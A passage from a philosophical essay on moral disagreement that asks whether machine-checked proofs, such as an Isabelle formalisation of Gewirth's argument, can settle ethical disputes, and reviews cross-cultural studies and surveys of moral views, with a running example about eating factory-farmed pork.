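Eric can't take the position in the last row, because he and Jane agree about the facts. Lean accepts all four arguments and gives no reason to prefer one. He learns from the exercise that he has to give something up, which he may not have known before.

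Lean also treats S as a bare letter, so the vagueness of "serious" and "small" makes no difference to the proof. Another of Dai's readers showed how this can go wrong with a joke proof that every whole number is interesting. If some weren't, the smallest of them would be interesting for being the smallest. Something similar can happen to Jane's principle. If we assume that a pleasure worth ten pounds is a small benefit, and that one more penny never turns a small benefit into a large one, a checker will accept a proof that a pleasure worth a million pounds is a small benefit.

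### Are mathematicians' axioms any safer?

Dai's guarantee has the same limit in mathematics. Proving a theorem rules out a counter-proof only within the same consistent set of axioms, the claims from which the proofs start. Clarke-Doane begins his reply to Rachels with this point. A mathematical proof shows that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Anybody could pick some moral claims, call them axioms and prove things from them in the same way.

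Rachels's defenders can reply that mathematical axioms are self-evident, so deriving a theorem from them shows that it is true. But Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that the axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems. Clarke-Doane's example is the axiom of replacement in set theory, which says, roughly, that if you replace each member of a set according to a definable rule, the result is also a set. This isn't obvious, and it implies that there are extremely large infinities. Clarke-Doane thinks it is plausible because it lets mathematicians prove other things they find plausible, much as a law of physics gains support from the observations it predicts. He concludes that mathematicians arrive at their axioms by something like reflective equilibrium. A proof can show them that an axiom conflicts with something they believed, but they still have to decide which of the two to give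 up.

Some experts also reject axioms and principles that most textbooks take for granted. According to the least upper bound principle, any collection of real numbers that has a ceiling has a lowest one. For example, the positive numbers whose squares are less than 2 all lie below 1.5, and also below 1.42, and their lowest ceiling is the square root of 2. Calculus rests on this principle, but the mathematician Hermann Weyl declared it false on any interpretation. Another mathematician, Edward Nelson, rejected mathematical induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every natural number has it. He even rejected the claim that every natural number has a successor.

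Nobody doubts that 1 + 1 = 2 except people who think all of mathematics rests on an error. Clarke-Doane replies that, likewise, only moral error theorists doubt that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. Agreement on such claims doesn't settle the wider disputes. Nelson can accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and keep his unorthodox arithmetic, just as Jane and Eric can both condemn cruelty to babies and still disagree about pigs.

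One objection is that Weyl and Nelson belong to a tiny minority, whereas moral disagreement is everywhere. Clarke-Doane answers that we should count only people who have a view on the question. Most mathematicians have no serious view about which axioms are true, because their work is to find out what follows from them. Among those who do, disagreement is notorious. People often blame moral disagreement on self-interest or religion, but disagreement about axioms is hard to explain that way, so he thinks it casts more doubt on the axioms than moral disputes cast on moral claims.

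The reply succeeds against Rachels, since mathematical proofs establish truths only with the help of premises that some experts reject. The argument about numbers is less convincing. Thousands of mathematicians use the standard axioms every day without seeing a need to ask whether they are true, a kind of agreement that ethics lacks. An engineer can also ignore Weyl's doubts when she designs a bridge, but doubt about whether pigs matter morally changes the verdict on Eric's breakfast.

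### A question that the axioms leave open

Even when mathematicians agree on their axioms, there may be no proof or disproof of a claim for a checker to accept. Two infinite collections have the same size if we can pair off their members one to one. The whole numbers pair off with the even numbers, but not with the real numbers, of which there are more. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no collection is bigger than the collection of whole numbers and smaller than the collection of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute this claim.

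So a checker for these axioms can be a sound and complete verifier of whether a claim follows from them, but it may not be a complete verifier of the truth about sets. If the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, the checker can never accept the correct answer. A mathematician who wants to settle the question has to propose a new axiom and persuade her colleagues to adopt it.

Jane and Eric are in a similar position. The cases they agree about don't settle the question of the pig farm, so they would need another principle, and each proposes one that the other rejects.

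Dai seems to accept much of this. In the discussion below his post, he offered "Which sets really exist?" as another question that people may be unable to reason about carefully. He also said he had claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, not that it is impossible. His critic compared moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans, who argued over whether there were irrational numbers before anyone had defined "number" rigorously. On this view, moral philosophers still need a rigorous definition of morality. Dai is doubtful because a good definition may be very complicated, so people searching for it can't use simplicity as a guide.

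The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, replied to Dai that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning as well as proof. He added that people also deny evolution, which is no reason to doubt it. He regards ethics as applied logic that starts from facts about human nature. His reply fairly corrects Dai's use of the word "logic", but it doesn't supply the verifier Dai was asking for. Jane and Eric are both human, and human nature has produced people who care about pigs as well as people who don't.

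### A moral argument that a machine has checked

If a moral argument started from premises that nobody could reject, a proof checker could do for ethics what Rachels thought it did for mathematics. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth believed that he had found such an argument. Like Korsgaard, he started from what people commit themselves to just by acting. In outline, each of us has to reason as follows:

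- I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen, so I regard that purpose as good.
- Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to pursue it.
- So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
- So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to interfere.
- So everyone who acts for purposes has the same right.

Gewirth named the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that a standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also ran a program that looks for small imaginary situations in which every axiom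 is true. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds, which shows that the axioms don't contradict one another. They wanted to find out whether the argument was valid, and say they did not aim to defend Gewirth's theory.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first had to repair Gewirth's argument. Besides the rules for "ought", the formal version has nine axioms about agency, goodness, freedom and interference, several of which Gewirth left out. One is a version of "seeking the good": if it is part of an agent's outlook that something is good for her, and it is possible, then it ought to come about. Another is that if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. A third connects interference with possibility. They call the problems they fixed minor, and they have a point, because the repaired argument still follows Gewirth's route from "I act" to "everyone has rights".

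But his critics object to precisely these repairs. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is very different from having a right to it. The formal proof gets from one to the other through an axiom about "seeking the good". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the resulting obligation as instrumental, the kind a person has because of what she wants. Yet the formula doesn't specify whose obligation it is, and a few lines later the proof uses the same "ought" to forbid everyone else to interfere. An egoist could agree that he ought, for his own purposes, to protect his freedom, but deny that anybody else has a reason to respect it. He would reject the axiom, and a machine check of the proof would give him no reason to change his mind. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the axiom the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work.

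The axiom about interference is odd in another way. In its formal version, someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is no longer possible. This implies that whenever something is impossible, such as being in two places at once, someone is interfering with it. A defender could probably find better wording, but would then have to run the proof again, since it uses this axiom to get from "my freedom ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with it".

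The proof doesn't settle whether pigs have rights either. It covers anyone who acts on a purpose, but the formal version leaves "acts on a purpose" undefined. Jane may say that a pig rooting for food is acting on a purpose. Eric may agree with Gewirth that a purpose has to be freely chosen, and say that pigs don't choose theirs.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalizes Kant's ethics, also in Isabelle. It represents a principle of action as a circumstance, an act and a goal, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". The software can then help work out which principles fail Kant's test. The system can't show that Kant was right, because his test is one of its axioms. Its user also still has to describe the principle correctly.

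This work shows what proof checking can contribute to ethics. A critic of Gewirth could previously suspect a gap somewhere in a long chain of reasoning, but now she can name the line of the proof she rejects, and his defenders know which line they have to argue for.

### Rival set theories and a single breakfast

Mathematicians don't need to settle every dispute over axioms. In flat geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point off that line, while in hyperbolic geometry many do. Mathematicians don't argue about which geometry is correct, since each describes its own kind of space. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane considers pluralism, the view that set theory works the same way. Mathematicians dispute the axiom of choice, according to which, for any collection of non-empty sets, some set contains one member picked from each. For a pluralist,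 there are sets that obey this axiom and things very like sets that don't, so people who seem to disagree about the axiom can both be right, each about their own subject.

Pluralism would explain how mathematicians can be right about objects that have no causal effect on them. Whichever consistent axioms they had chosen, those axioms would have described something.

In ethics, suppose that there are two properties, ought-J, which depends on all suffering, and ought-E, which depends only on the suffering of people and pets. Eric ought-J to leave the bacon in the shop, and it isn't the case that he ought-E to. Both statements are true, and a checker could accept a proof of each. A mathematician can use the axiom of choice in one proof and work without it in another, but Eric can't both buy the bacon and not buy it. Even if he knows all the facts about ought-J and ought-E, he will still wonder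 what to do.

Clarke-Doane argues that if knowing about both properties doesn't settle what to do, then knowing about just one of them doesn't either, even if it is the property that our word "ought" refers to. He calls this a new open question argument, after Moore's. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he concludes that even if realists are right that there are moral truths that don't depend on us, and we know many of them, that knowledge doesn't settle what to do.

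A realist could answer that one of the two properties is special because it really has authority over us. Clarke-Doane asks what "special" means. If it is an ordinary descriptive feature, Eric can know that ought-J has it and still wonder whether to buy the bacon. If it is an evaluative feature, it will have a rival version too, and the same question will arise again. Another reply is that anyone who sincerely concludes "I ought not to buy this" has already taken a stand against buying it, so no question remains. That is plausible, but it makes the judgment look less like the discovery of a fact and more like the plans that expressivists describe. Clarke-Doane reaches much the same conclusion and credits it to Blackburn.

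Some also object that the contrast with mathematics is false, because pluralists about sets still have to decide which kind of set to work with. Clarke-Doane agrees that they do, but says that people expect moral facts, unlike mathematical facts, to determine what they should do.

In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane makes one exception to pluralism, which matters for proof checkers. He holds that arithmetical questions have a single correct answer, even where set theories may differ on them. A computer that searched through every proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic, and stopped only if it reached "0 = 1", would either stop one day or run forever. If there were no fact about which, there would be no fact about whether the axioms are consistent, and claims about what follows from what would have no firm basis. So when Lean accepts Jane's argument and Eric's,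 it is right that each conclusion follows from its premises, and this doesn't vary with anyone's moral or mathematical starting point.

### What would close the gap

Mathematics has an advantage over ethics that doesn't depend on proof. Scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe and, as Harman argued, never seem to need moral principles for that. One of Dai's readers argued that anyone who gets their mathematics badly enough wrong can't pay the rent. Clarke-Doane grants that some mathematical claims may have better support from observation than any moral claim. But he denies that this is true of all mathematics, since science can probably do without much of set theory, including the axiom of replacement. The philosopher Paul Horwich has since argued for the advantage again, and Clarke-Doane replies that his argument needs a clear line between mathematical and physical things,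 which modern physics doesn't provide. Even so, lorries driving over a bridge test the arithmetic used to design it, whereas Jane's principle about suffering has no such test.

The larger difference is in what people want to know. Mathematicians can spend whole careers asking whether a statement follows from certain axioms, and a proof checker can settle such questions completely. Jane and Eric can ask what follows from her principle, get an equally good answer, and agree on it. But Eric wanted to know whether to buy the bacon, and he can't use an answer that depends on accepting Jane's principle.

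To reach a verdict from there, Jane and Eric would need premises precise enough to check, strong enough to decide the case, and acceptable to both before they see where the premises lead. Their shared judgments about cats and dogs are too weak to decide it. Jane's principle about suffering is strong enough, but Eric rejects it. Gewirth tried to meet all three conditions by starting from what he thought nobody who acts could deny, but some people who act do deny that they are "seeking the good".

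A group can also simply adopt a set of premises, as a hospital does when it writes an ethical code. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents a framework for translating such codes into a form that theorem provers can use, with Gewirth's argument as one of its test cases. With a good translation, staff could check whether a decision complies with the code, or whether two of its rules conflict. If Jane and Eric adopted a precise rule about whose suffering counts, they could use a checker to work out what it implied about the bacon. They would then be in the same position as mathematicians who share a set of axioms. Jane could still ask whether their rule is true, as Weyl asked about the least upper bound principle.

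## How much moral disagreement would survive full information and careful reasoning

Jane and Eric found no premise that both accepted and that settled their case. They might find one if they knew more or thought for longer, or they might still disagree however well they inquired. Most realists can accept their current disagreement, but many would be troubled if no amount of inquiry could end it.

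Disagreement alone is weak evidence that there is no fact to find, as the dispute over the age of the Earth shows. But scientists largely settled that dispute once they had better evidence. Radical disagreement is disagreement that would persist in the best conditions of inquiry people could reach. It is awkward for realists because most of them think people can discover moral facts, and the philosopher David Wiggins held that a truth should win agreement when circumstances are favourable. A realist could say instead that moral facts exist but nobody can find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shafer-Landau as saying that this position has "about zero appeal".

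Some realists expect less agreement. They point out that scientists also have some long-running disagreements, and that a few moral questions may be too hard for us or too vague to have an answer. Vagueness can explain only some of the lasting disagreement, because experts who noticed that a question was vague would presumably stop being confident about it, and many of the fiercest disputes are between confident experts.

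### Disagreements that realists can explain

Some disagreements may be only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, but each is judging only its own circumstances, both judgments could follow from shared principles. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, mentions infanticide as a similar case. Two societies might both believe that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but only one may live in them.

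Realists have several explanations for the disagreements that are real:

- People hold different non-moral beliefs, for example about what a new drug law would do to addicts.
- Self-interest makes people resist views that condemn what they want to do. Thomas Nagel and Shafer-Landau think this helps explain why people disagree more in ethics than in subjects where they have less to lose.
- Prejudice or a lack of imagination keeps people from seeing what an act does to someone else.
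- Most people never try to make their moral opinions systematic. Parfit added that even philosophers have pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

The most popular explanation of moral disagreement is that people are ignorant of non-moral facts. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that this explanation usually fails. One reason is that a belief that sounds factual may really be a moral one. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews, so he can't have thought that they lacked the intelligence to follow him. His complaint was that they denied the divinity of Christ, and by "human" he meant something like "worthy of respect".

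The other reason is that people often form a moral opinion first and then find facts to support it. Someone who says that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease would probably still want them dead if they didn't. Smyth asks readers whether they would change their minds about the death penalty if the other side turned out to be right about deterrence, and expects that most would not.

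Smyth offers a rough calculation that assumes 75% of moral beliefs come from gut feeling and 25% from beliefs about the facts. If we pick two opposed beliefs at random, the chance that both come from beliefs about the facts is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the chance that both come from gut feeling is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. In the remaining 38% of cases, one belief comes from each source, and better information might or might not bring the two people together. The 75% figure is an assumption, though a cautious one compared with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. The calculation also assumes that the sources of the two beliefs are independent, which seems doubtful because people argue about the facts more on some topics than on others.

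Jane and Eric agree on the facts, so a moral realist would have to explain their disagreement some other way. Perhaps Eric's fondness for bacon biases him, or one of them hasn't thought seriously about the question. Researchers have looked for real disputes that can't be explained by factual disagreement, bias or a lack of serious thought.

### Birds, insults and a riot

The philosopher Richard Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in 1954. He learned that Hopi children would catch birds, tie them to strings and play with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. Brandt looked for a non-moral belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic moral attitudes.

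Of these studies, Brandt's comes closest to the dispute between Jane and Eric. But he learned what the Hopi thought by talking to informants, and he did not test how they or white Americans would judge after long reflection. Michele Moody-Adams has criticised the study, arguing that an outsider can't easily establish that two cultures understand an act in the same way. A Hopi parent and a visitor from Michigan might describe the game in the same words but understand it differently.

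In the 1990s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute this to a Southern culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with force. Many early settlers there came from herding families, whose animals were safer if thieves expected a violent response.

In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call violence in response to an insult "extremely justified", and to think less of a man who did not fight back. Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from invented job applicants. One applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer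 than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that this difference would probably survive ideal conditions. They see no sign that either group is irrational, and doubt that Southerners profit from being quick to fight. The two groups also seem to agree about what counts as an insult. Brian Leiter and others reply that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may think it somewhat less bad. An employer could feel sorry for the man in the brawl without believing that he acted rightly.

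*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) rejects herding as the explanation for honour cultures and treats honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, the gap between honour cultures and liberal ones is deeper, which supports Doris and Plakias's argument. But the paper's abstract also says that the rules of honour remain morally plausible in some contexts, and concludes that realists should be pluralists, who accept more than one sound set of values.

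Doris and Plakias also rely on an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, who told Chinese and American students about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, the authorities don't know who the murderer is, but unless they punish someone at once, there will be a riot and many people will die, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong and the Chinese students that it was right. The two groups gave much the same answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether a riot would cause suffering.

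This study is better than the others at ruling out non-moral disagreement, because the researchers checked for it. The students also had nothing to gain from either answer. But the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests they also thought he had suffered an injustice. Fitzpatrick takes this as a sign that both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but disagreed about which mattered more in this case.

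### Accidents in ten societies

A larger study measured how much people care whether a wrongdoer acted on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Each participant heard four short stories, about hitting someone, stealing, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the culprit acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

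Across the ten societies combined, intent multiplied the odds of a rating one point harsher by about five. The factor was about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

In a second set of stories, one man hit another for different reasons. People in all ten societies accepted self-defence as an excuse, and also the need to reach a bucket to put out a fire when the other man was blocking the way. The attacker's sincere belief that it was good to hit weak people to toughen them up did not help him in any society. Barrett and colleagues think this may mean that people nearly everywhere believe in some form of moral objectivity.

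The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the numbers were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), he pointed out that the Yasawans gave nearly everything similarly mild ratings, and suggested that they may have thought it polite to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Barrett replied that differences of interpretation might account for "some, much, or all" of the variation, and that the team had chosen to collect systematic data from many places rather than study a few in depth.

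Barrett and Saxe (2021) later reinterpreted the results in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, pointing out that every society considers intentions in some situations and ignores them in others. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people accept an apology and repayment from someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, but call a village assembly if he did it on purpose. The incest example also involves a difference in non-moral belief, since someone who expected incest to ruin the harvest might well think the couple's ignorance irrelevant.

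These studies show that people's moral judgments vary and that obvious ignorance doesn't always explain the variation. But none of the participants had gone through anything like ideal inquiry before answering.

### What people everywhere seem to share

In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for passages about seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They could tell how people judged the behaviour in 962 passages, and in 961 of those people thought it morally good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid.

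This is strong evidence that some broad values are very common, but the records don't show how people in these societies would choose between two of them. Two people may both value loyalty to family and fairness to strangers, and still disagree about whether a mother should hire her own son. The seven behaviours are also all forms of cooperation between people, so a person could endorse all of them and still eat meat.

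Some realists appeal to changes in moral views over time. Smyth says that support for slavery was virtually universal across cultures before 1700, and hardly anyone now defends it. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that this change is part of a long movement towards liberal values, which also includes the decline of judicial torture and the spread of equal rights for women. He thinks the best explanation is that societies have been slowly correcting their mistakes about objective moral truths.

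Moral codes may have become more alike for other reasons. A few powerful societies may have spread their own values by trade, conquest and example, and Fitzpatrick notes that this would not be agreement on the truth. Mackie thought that people's moral codes reflect their ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. If so, moral codes might become more alike because people's lives have. Huemer thinks that such explanations don't make clear why societies moved towards liberal values and not away from them. His case would be stronger if societies that had little contact with each other had given up slavery for similar reasons. A trend towards equal concern for human beings also doesn't show how far concern should extend, for example whether it should include pigs.

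### What philosophers think

Leiter argues that we should look at disagreement among philosophers, since they know the arguments and have spent years thinking about them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers put 100 questions to professional philosophers, and 1,785 took part. The figures below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer. Respondents could also give other answers or none.

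| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Which normative theory is best? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible, without special circumstances? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, only products such as milk and eggs 26%, neither 18% |

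Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character the acts express. Philosophers are divided almost evenly among these theories, but large majorities agree on capital punishment and abortion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent evidence of clear majorities among ethicists on several supposedly contested questions. One survey reached 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists, through popular philosophy blogs. A second invited 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 replied. Opinion was evenly split on only a minority of about 100 issues. Everyone in the second survey condemned slavery. Most ethicists in both surveys thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, but opinion changed dramatically for animals raised humanely.

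Most ethicists side with Jane, while the public seems closer to Eric. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans consider immoral*, 96% of American adults in spring 2025 said that eating meat was morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Pew asked about meat in general, and some of those people might object to factory farms if they thought about them. If they did, that would be evidence that reflection and information change minds on this question. But ethicists may also differ from the public for other reasons, including who chooses to study ethics.

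The two surveys of ethicists found about ten liberals for every conservative. One reply to concern about this imbalance is that liberals who disagree about normative theory still reach the same verdicts on particular cases, and that some conservatives agreed with them about guns and same-sex marriage. But the second survey had 48 participants, so only about four can have been conservatives. In each survey, only a quarter of the conservatives thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong.

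Surveys of ethicists and bioethicists also give different results. Among ethicists who specialised in assisted dying and gave a definite answer, 78% thought it permissible for doctors to help patients die. A survey of 824 bioethicists found less agreement, and Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, puts the share of American bioethicists who accept the practice at half. Some of the difference may arise because the 78% figure excludes people who said "it depends". *Bioethicists Today*, which reports the survey of 824, also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues. If that is also true of ethicists, their agreement on cases may depend more on theory than it appears to.

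### Why no study has isolated radical disagreement

Philosophers know more about moral arguments than most people, but they do not reason under ideal conditions. They have biases, and the order in which they consider cases can affect their judgments. A 2023 dissertation, *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, suggests that philosophers disagree because they have different evidence, an explanation that a moral realist can accept.

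The ideal conditions are also hard to specify. Fitzpatrick points out that if they required people to know everything, no human could meet them, and if they were easy to meet, disagreement would obviously survive them. Smyth goes further and claims that the diversity of views among real people is no evidence at all about what ideal inquirers would think. That seems too strong, since if a dispute lasts after people have corrected several mistakes, that is at least some reason to expect it to last after they correct a few more.

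The more basic difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many treat emotion as a distortion, while others, such as Martha Nussbaum, think emotions can help people notice what matters. If Jane condemns the farm because the pigs' distress upsets her, the first group will want to correct for her feelings, and the second may want Eric to share them. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, found that what they call radical disagreements stay intractable even under ideal conditions, but also that these disagreements involve emotions too intense for compromise. On the first group's view, people with emotions that intense are not in ideal conditions.

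Fitzpatrick argues that people absorb their community's moral rules automatically and seldom examine them, so the disagreements in these studies might disappear if people pursued reflective equilibrium. Smyth answers that this would also count against the realist's own beliefs, since most people who oppose slavery absorbed that view from their culture rather than reaching it by reflective equilibrium. The 2023 dissertation expresses doubt that the method would lead people to agree at all. Philosophers also dispute how to carry it out, so it is hard to tell whether any participant in a study has done so competently.

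### What a decisive study would have to do

Researchers would first need a list of shortcomings that realists and their critics both accept before seeing any results. The list could include factual mistakes and a financial stake in the answer. It could not include indifference to pigs, because that would settle the dispute by definition. The same restriction applies to the traits of Firth's ideal observer.

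Researchers would then recruit people from societies with different moral traditions, including people who excuse factory farming and people who condemn it. Before comparing answers, they would have to check that participants in each society understood the farm, the questions and the scale in the same way. They would also need to separate "it was wrong, but I forgive him" from "it wasn't wrong". When they corrected a participant's factual mistake, they would record whether her moral opinion changed, which would test Smyth's claim directly.

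After that, the participants would need years to study the arguments. The researchers would vary the order of the arguments at random and keep some groups apart, because people who talk every week may come to agree out of politeness. Suppose that 100 participants excuse the farm at the start, and that 70 still do after one year, 55 after two and 50 after three. If the share then stayed at about half for several more years in every group, whatever the order of the arguments, that would be good evidence that the disagreement is radical. If it kept falling in every group, a realist would have good reason to expect agreement in the end.

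Realists and their critics would also have to agree beforehand on how long to wait. Otherwise, if 50 people still excused the farm after a decade, Parfit's point that moral inquiry is young would be as good a reason to wait a second decade as it was to wait the first.

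## Whether lasting reasonable disagreement means that no one is in error

Suppose that someone ran the decisive study and it went badly for realists. Jane and Eric, who took part, studied the arguments for years and corrected every mistake that anyone could point out, but she still condemns the farm and he still excuses it. They now have a reasonable disagreement, meaning one between people who reason competently, in good faith and on similar evidence. Suppose also that it will never end.

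Even if Jane and Eric are both reasonable and never come to agree, it doesn't follow that neither is in error. Two careful doctors can study the same scan and reach different diagnoses, and at least one of them is wrong. A philosopher who wants to draw a conclusion about morality from lasting disagreement needs another premise. Mackie concluded that there is no moral fact for Jane or Eric to get wrong. Wright asks whether their disagreement means that one of them must have fallen short in some way. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that even if one of them is right, that person doesn't know it.

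### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie accepted that disagreement alone doesn't rule out a fact, so he argued from what best explains it:

1. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that people's codes reflect their ways of life. It is less plausible that people perceive objective values and that most of them perceive them badly.
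3. So there are no objective values.

He called this the argument from relativity, although he used it to support the error theory and not relativism.

Realists can attribute some moral disagreement to different beliefs about the facts. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, agrees but finds it very unlikely that such beliefs explain all of it. For example, we wouldn't expect a Nazi to start supporting human rights after learning about the physiology of pain. Enoch also asks whether disagreement needs a special explanation. People have limited minds, so perhaps we should expect them to disagree and be surprised when they don't.

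The realist's appeal to self-interest is a better reply to the claim about ways of life. Enoch's example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's view that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they were right, we would expect nearly everyone to deny it, because accepting it would mean giving up most of what we own or thinking of ourselves as terrible people. It would also be surprising if the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it. Self-interest explains why moral codes tend to fit ways of life, as Mackie himself observed. People also argue more about scientific questions when they have a stake in the answer, as some creationists do in the case of evolution.

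This explains many real disputes, but it is less useful for our hypothetical one. Eric gave up bacon years ago, though a realist could say that he still doesn't want to think badly of his parents, who raised him on it. But if the researchers had looked for that bias and corrected it, the realist would need another explanation.

Even if people's ways of life explain all their moral opinions, it doesn't follow that there are no moral facts. Suppose Jane grew up among vegetarians and Eric grew up on a pig farm, and this fully explains their views on eating meat. One of them may still be right, just as a child may be right that the Earth is round even if she believes it only because her teacher told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that the best explanation of moral variation *rules out* moral facts from the claim that it *doesn't require* them. Mackie's explanation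 supports only the second, weaker claim.

The weaker claim still matters because, if ways of life explained people's agreements as well as their disagreements, realists such as Huemer would lose some of their evidence, and Harman's doubts about moral facts would gain support. Enoch concedes that realism is somewhat less plausible without support from agreement, but his main argument for it, which is based on what we need when we deliberate, doesn't depend on agreement.

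### Would the truth win agreement?

Mackie's argument would be more direct if realism predicted agreement that we don't find. Wiggins's premise would supply the prediction: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Applied to our case, the argument is:

1. If a moral claim is true, people would come to agree on it in favourable circumstances.
2. Jane and Eric would not come to agree, even in favourable circumstances, that eating the meat is wrong.
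3. So it isn't true that eating the meat is wrong.

This doesn't help Eric much, because he and Jane would never agree that eating the meat *isn't* wrong either, so by the same reasoning that claim isn't true. This is also awkward for error theorists like Mackie. They accept that eating the meat isn't wrong, since they think nothing is, but Jane will always deny it. They would have to apply the premise only to claims that ascribe a moral property, and explain why it doesn't apply to denials of those claims.

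Most of the debate is about the convergence premise. Some number of people were in Rome when Caesar died, although historians will never agree on it. Enoch sees no reason to think that moral truth must be discoverable unless one already rejects realism. *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, by Sampson, describes a reason that Rach Cosker-Rowland gave in 2016 for thinking it must be. A moral fact is supposed to make a difference to how someone ought to act. If no possible person could discover whether eating meat is wrong, the answer couldn't make a difference to how anyone ought to live, so on this view there would be no answer. There can still be a fact about Rome's population that no one could discover, because that fact doesn't have to guide anybody.

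This makes the premise more plausible for ethics than for history, but a realist can resist it. If a mushroom contained a poison that no test could ever detect, it would be reasonable in one sense to eat it, though in another sense nobody ought to. If "ought" has the second sense, what people ought to do can depend on facts that nobody can discover.

Realists can also accept a weaker premise, that people can know *some* moral facts in favourable circumstances, and nearly everyone's agreement that it is wrong to burn cats for fun is enough to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers disagree mostly about very general and theoretical claims, and that realists needn't say whether anyone can know those. This is a good defence of realism as a whole, but the dispute between Jane and Eric isn't very theoretical. A realist who used the defence here would have to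 say that there may be a fact about Eric's breakfast that he could never discover.

### Wright's test: must someone have fallen short?

If two working cameras photograph the same scene from the same spot, the pictures should match. If they don't, one camera is faulty or the conditions were different. Wright applied this idea to judgment in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). If our judgments on a subject represent facts, two people can disagree only if at least one has a cognitive shortcoming, such as missing information, distraction or prejudice. Wright says a subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that every disagreement about it, except those due to vagueness, involves such a shortcoming. Humour doesn't seem to have it, because Jane can find a joke funny and Eric can find it dull without either having such a shortcoming.

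We can turn this into an argument about ethics:

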